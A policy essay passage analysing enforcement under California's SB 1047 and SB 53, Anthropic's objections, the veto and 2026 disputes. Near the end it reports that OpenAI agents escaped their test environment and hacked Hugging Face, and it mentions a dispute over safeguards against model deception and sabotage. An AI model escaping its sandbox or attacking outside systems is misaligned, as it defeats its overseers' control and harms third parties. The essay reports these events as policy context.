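The biggest difference between Anthropic's proposal and the final text was who decided whether an SSP was good enough. Anthropic wanted developers to decide what their SSPs contained, and courts to consider an SSP's quality only after a catastrophe. The final text replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases, and made the quality of the SSP relevant to whether a developer had met that standard. A court could also consider how the SSP compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. Because these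 factors applied even when no harm had occurred, the Attorney General could have asked a judge to find an SSP inadequate and order the developer to improve it, or to withhold the model until it did.

Anthropic's argument that nobody yet knew the right standards applies to such an order as well as to a penalty. An order to rewrite a plan would usually cost a developer much less than $20 million, but an order to keep a model off the market for several months could cost far more.

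## How the objection was put after the amendments

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Governor Newsom on August 21, 2024, six days after Wiener announced the amendments. He said Anthropic now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). He described the amended bill as halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed in July.

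Amodei described pre-harm enforcement as "substantially narrowed" but still present in two places. The Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, could influence what outside auditors looked for, and the Attorney General could still obtain an injunction before any harm. In July, Anthropic had not distinguished penalties from court orders. By August, it had largely stopped complaining about penalties, and Amodei did not object to the ones that remained for minor injuries and imminent danger.

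### Audits shaped by the state

The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division and gave some of its work to GovOps. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, GovOps would issue voluntary safety guidance for developers and binding rules for auditors. The Board of Frontier Models would have to approve both, and the governor would appoint five of its nine members. Every developer of a covered model would have to hire an auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

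Amodei worried about how the voluntary guidance and the audit rules would interact. For example, the guidance might recommend a particular test for whether a model could help make a biological weapon, and the audit rules might require auditors to record any departure from the guidance. A developer could still use its own test, but the auditor would also have to judge whether the developer had taken "reasonable care", and might report that it had not. The developer would then have to publish a redacted version of the report and send it to the Attorney General, who could ask for the full one, so the state would have an expert's finding against the developer before any harm had occurred.

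That finding could not have led to a civil penalty against the developer unless the violation caused harm or posed an imminent danger. It would mainly have helped the Attorney General get an injunction, so Amodei's two concerns were the same concern. The auditors could have owed penalties even if nobody was hurt, which would have given them some reason to side with the state in doubtful cases.

The binding rules were meant to ensure the integrity, independence, efficiency and effectiveness of audits. A rule that effectively required developers to run particular tests could have been challenged. Amodei himself thought the arrangement would probably not cause unnecessary enforcement and could even produce clear standards for auditors if officials handled it well. The ambiguity he complained of was real, but it would have caused harm only if several officials had stretched their powers in the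 same direction.

### Injunctions before harm

Amodei was right that the final section 22606 allowed injunctions before harm. His only slip was writing that the Attorney General "retains" this broad authority, when the amendments had widened it.

Amodei called the power "a vector for overreach" but gave no example. A week before a launch, the Attorney General could have told a developer that its safety and security protocol was inadequate and threatened to seek an order holding the model back. The developer might then have agreed to changes that no judge would have ordered, because a delay would have cost more. Amodei also warned against using the bill for unrelated goals. An Attorney General who disliked a product for another reason could have looked for a late report or a missing audit to sue over. A judge would still have had to grant the order, and most judges would probably have hesitated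 to stop a launch over a late report.

Supporters expected the state to use injunctions sparingly. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that public pressure on careless developers would come first and that the state would seek an injunction if the situation was dire enough. Section 22606 did not require the Attorney General to wait for a dire situation. A reply to a reader on the LessWrong copy of the guide points out that the state could also have sought an injunction against a developer that published no safety and security protocol. This is awkward for Anthropic's complaint, because in July the company had wanted the state to be able to act against such a developer.

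Amodei thought the remaining burdens would be manageable if the executive branch was judicious. It was sensible to ask Newsom for this with regard to GovOps, but Californians elect their Attorney General separately, so Newsom could not have promised that the Attorney General would show restraint.

### Whether later statements matched the amended text

Most of the bill's other opponents did not discuss the amended enforcement rules. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two members of Congress from California, wrote to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas on August 19. They acknowledged that the amendments had made the bill clearer and more flexible, but they still opposed it. They argued that the standards and tests it relied on were badly underdeveloped, that it would damage open-source development, and that the state should defer to Congress. They did not mention penalties or the Attorney General. Anthropic's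 argument also started from the underdeveloped standards, but Lofgren and Eshoo treated them as a reason not to have the law at all, so moving penalties to a later point would not have answered their objection.

On August 22, *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and said that they duplicated federal work and could deter small businesses from using open-source models. It too left out the timing of enforcement.

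A coalition letter of August 23, published by the trade association CCIA (2024), came closer to this objection. The coalition conceded that the amendments had touched on some concerns, such as perjury, but objected that developers were still liable for "any potential harm" from models built on theirs. That phrase is too vague for the complaint to be judged. If it meant harm that had not happened yet, the amendments had already dealt with the complaint as far as penalties went, except where danger was imminent. If it meant harm that other people's versions of a model might cause, the coalition was objecting to who would be liable, which the amendments on timing did not address.

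The law firm Pillsbury made a plainer mistake in a summary from the second half of September, which listed penalties of 10 and 30 percent for violations, with no harm condition. That description was a month out of date, but the rest of the summary followed the amended bill, including the new statements of compliance and the role of GovOps, so clients had no reason to suspect the error. Pillsbury also told clients that the state might suspend a model until its developer complied, which fairly describes what an injunction could have done.

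Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* reported that the Attorney General could sue if developers were "not compliant". This was literally true before and after the amendments, but it is too vague to count as right or wrong about the objection because it does not specify what the state could win. The article later reported Amodei's remarks about injunctions.

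When Newsom vetoed the bill, the Los Angeles Times, in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), reported that the state could have held developers liable if their models caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. That was accurate about penalties but omitted injunctions. The National Law Review listed both remedies but slightly understated developers' liability. It limited the penalties to "significant" property damage, a word the clause did not contain, and did not mention imminent danger.

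By 2025 the objection was fading from accounts of the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its analysis for a July hearing, described SB 1047 as a bill about safety protocols, shutdown, audits and a new state board, and did not mention penalties before harm. In a statement that September, Anthropic (2025) attributed the bill's troubles to "prescriptive technical mandates". The phrase suits the early drafts better than the amended bill, which Amodei had praised in 2024 for requiring an SSP while leaving the details to the developer. The amended bill did, however, still require every developer to be able to shut its model down.

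### The veto

*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) does not cite the timing of enforcement as a reason for rejecting the bill. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and was not based on empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities.

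In his veto message, Newsom did not mention the Attorney General, civil penalties or injunctions. He agreed with Wiener about acting early, writing that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he called for "clear and enforceable" consequences for bad actors. Nothing in the message suggests that he vetoed the bill because it allowed enforcement before harm occurred, though he may not have given all his reasons there. Pillsbury noted that he had spoken on September 17 of the bill's potential "chilling effect", which could have included fear of penalties.

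### Penalties without harm in SB 53

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, Senate Bill 53, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes it as the first enforceable framework in the United States for the most advanced AI systems. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which is close to the safety and security protocol in SB 1047.

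The penalties are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A large developer can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it does any of four things:

- fails to publish or send the state a document the law requires;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits;
- fails to report a safety incident;
- breaks its own framework.

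Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and no harm needs to have occurred. The section does not mention injunctions, so the Attorney General would need another law to seek one. SB 53 therefore reversed the arrangement in the final version of SB 1047, under which the state could have obtained an injunction without harm but usually not a penalty.

The table compares the two with Anthropic's July 2024 proposal, for a developer whose conduct has neither hurt anyone nor created an imminent danger.

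| What the developer did | Anthropic's proposal | Final SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published no safety plan | Enforcement, remedy unspecified | Injunction | Penalty |
| Broke its own plan | Enforcement, remedy unspecified | Injunction | Penalty |
| Lied about its plan | Enforcement, remedy unspecified | Injunction | Penalty |
| Failed to report an incident | Not on its list | Injunction | Penalty |
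| Followed a weak plan | None | Injunction possible | None, if the plan covers the required topics |

SB 53 is very close to the first half of what Anthropic asked for, which was early enforcement of a plan that the developer writes itself. It also gives developers the same 15 days to report most incidents. Its list of penalties has no equivalent of Anthropic's third situation, an imminent catastrophic risk.

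SB 53 omits the second half of the proposal, shared liability after a catastrophe. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that SB 53, unlike its predecessor, does not make developers liable for harm their models do, and that Wiener advertised this. Victims can still sue under ordinary negligence law. But Amodei had warned in his August 2024 letter that transparency alone would let companies declare very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval, and he had wanted "harder incentives" as well. SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking their promises but does nothing to make those promises demanding, and it may even encourage developers to promise less.

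Anthropic endorsed the bill anyway. It preferred federal regulation but did not want to wait for it. It liked that the bill relied on disclosure, exempted smaller companies and legally required practices that Anthropic and its main competitors already followed. Without such a law, it argued, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. It listed monetary penalties for violating a framework among the bill's achievements and did not discuss whether harm should have to occur before a penalty. It also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules.

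This is consistent with its position in July 2024, when it objected to large penalties for missing someone else's standard. SB 53 sets no state standard for the quality of a plan, and its penalties are small. For the skipped test in the earlier example, the April 2024 text of SB 1047 allowed a penalty of $20 million. SB 53 allows at most $1 million, which is half a percent of the computing cost in that example.

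Critics of SB 53 complain that enforcement is too weak. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) suggests that a $1 million penalty may be trivial for companies this large and notes that injured people cannot sue under the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. In July 2025 the Assembly committee proposed yearly outside audits starting in 2030, but the final law left them out. SB 53's own enforcement scheme includes neither audits nor injunctions, Amodei's two remaining worries about SB 1047.

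Ziosi and colleagues (2026) view SB 53 more favorably in *Trust but Verify*, as a way to gather evidence for later rules. They worry, as Anthropic did in 2024, that regulating too soon could entrench ineffective policies, but also that waiting could leave the public exposed. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, as laws built on safety frameworks and incident reports. The RAISE Act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

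### Enforcement in 2026

The first public dispute over SB 53 concerned an alleged breach that was not said to have hurt anyone. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring special safeguards against deception and sabotage by any such model, and said that OpenAI had not put them in place.

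OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also operate independently over long periods, and that its tests suggested the model could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of independence. Nathan Calvin, by then at Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

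This dispute weakens the case that the state can easily enforce a developer's own promises. In 2024, Anthropic had wanted to limit enforcement before harm to such promises because a court would not need to know what good safety practice was. But a court would still have to decide what OpenAI had promised and whether an uncertain test met that promise. Anthropic had found similar ambiguities in its own policy. Penalizing a developer over such a disagreement would raise some of the old concerns about fairness, though the penalty would be at most $1 million per violation.

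Later that year, OpenAI's agents caused actual damage when they escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Wiener thought Newsom should have signed SB 1047. That bill might well have required a report, because its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

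Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. By then, OpenAI had notified 100 outside organizations about misbehaving models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta sued in mid-November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accused the company of misleading the public and of endangering it by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Bonta also called OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

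Public nuisance is an old doctrine under which the state can ask a court to end a condition that endangers the public. It does not depend on SB 53 or any other AI law. If courts accept that it covers unsafe AI development, California may already have had some of the power that worried Amodei in SB 1047, which was the power to seek court orders before harm occurred. The OpenAI suit is an imperfect test of that, because it followed real intrusions into other organizations' systems.
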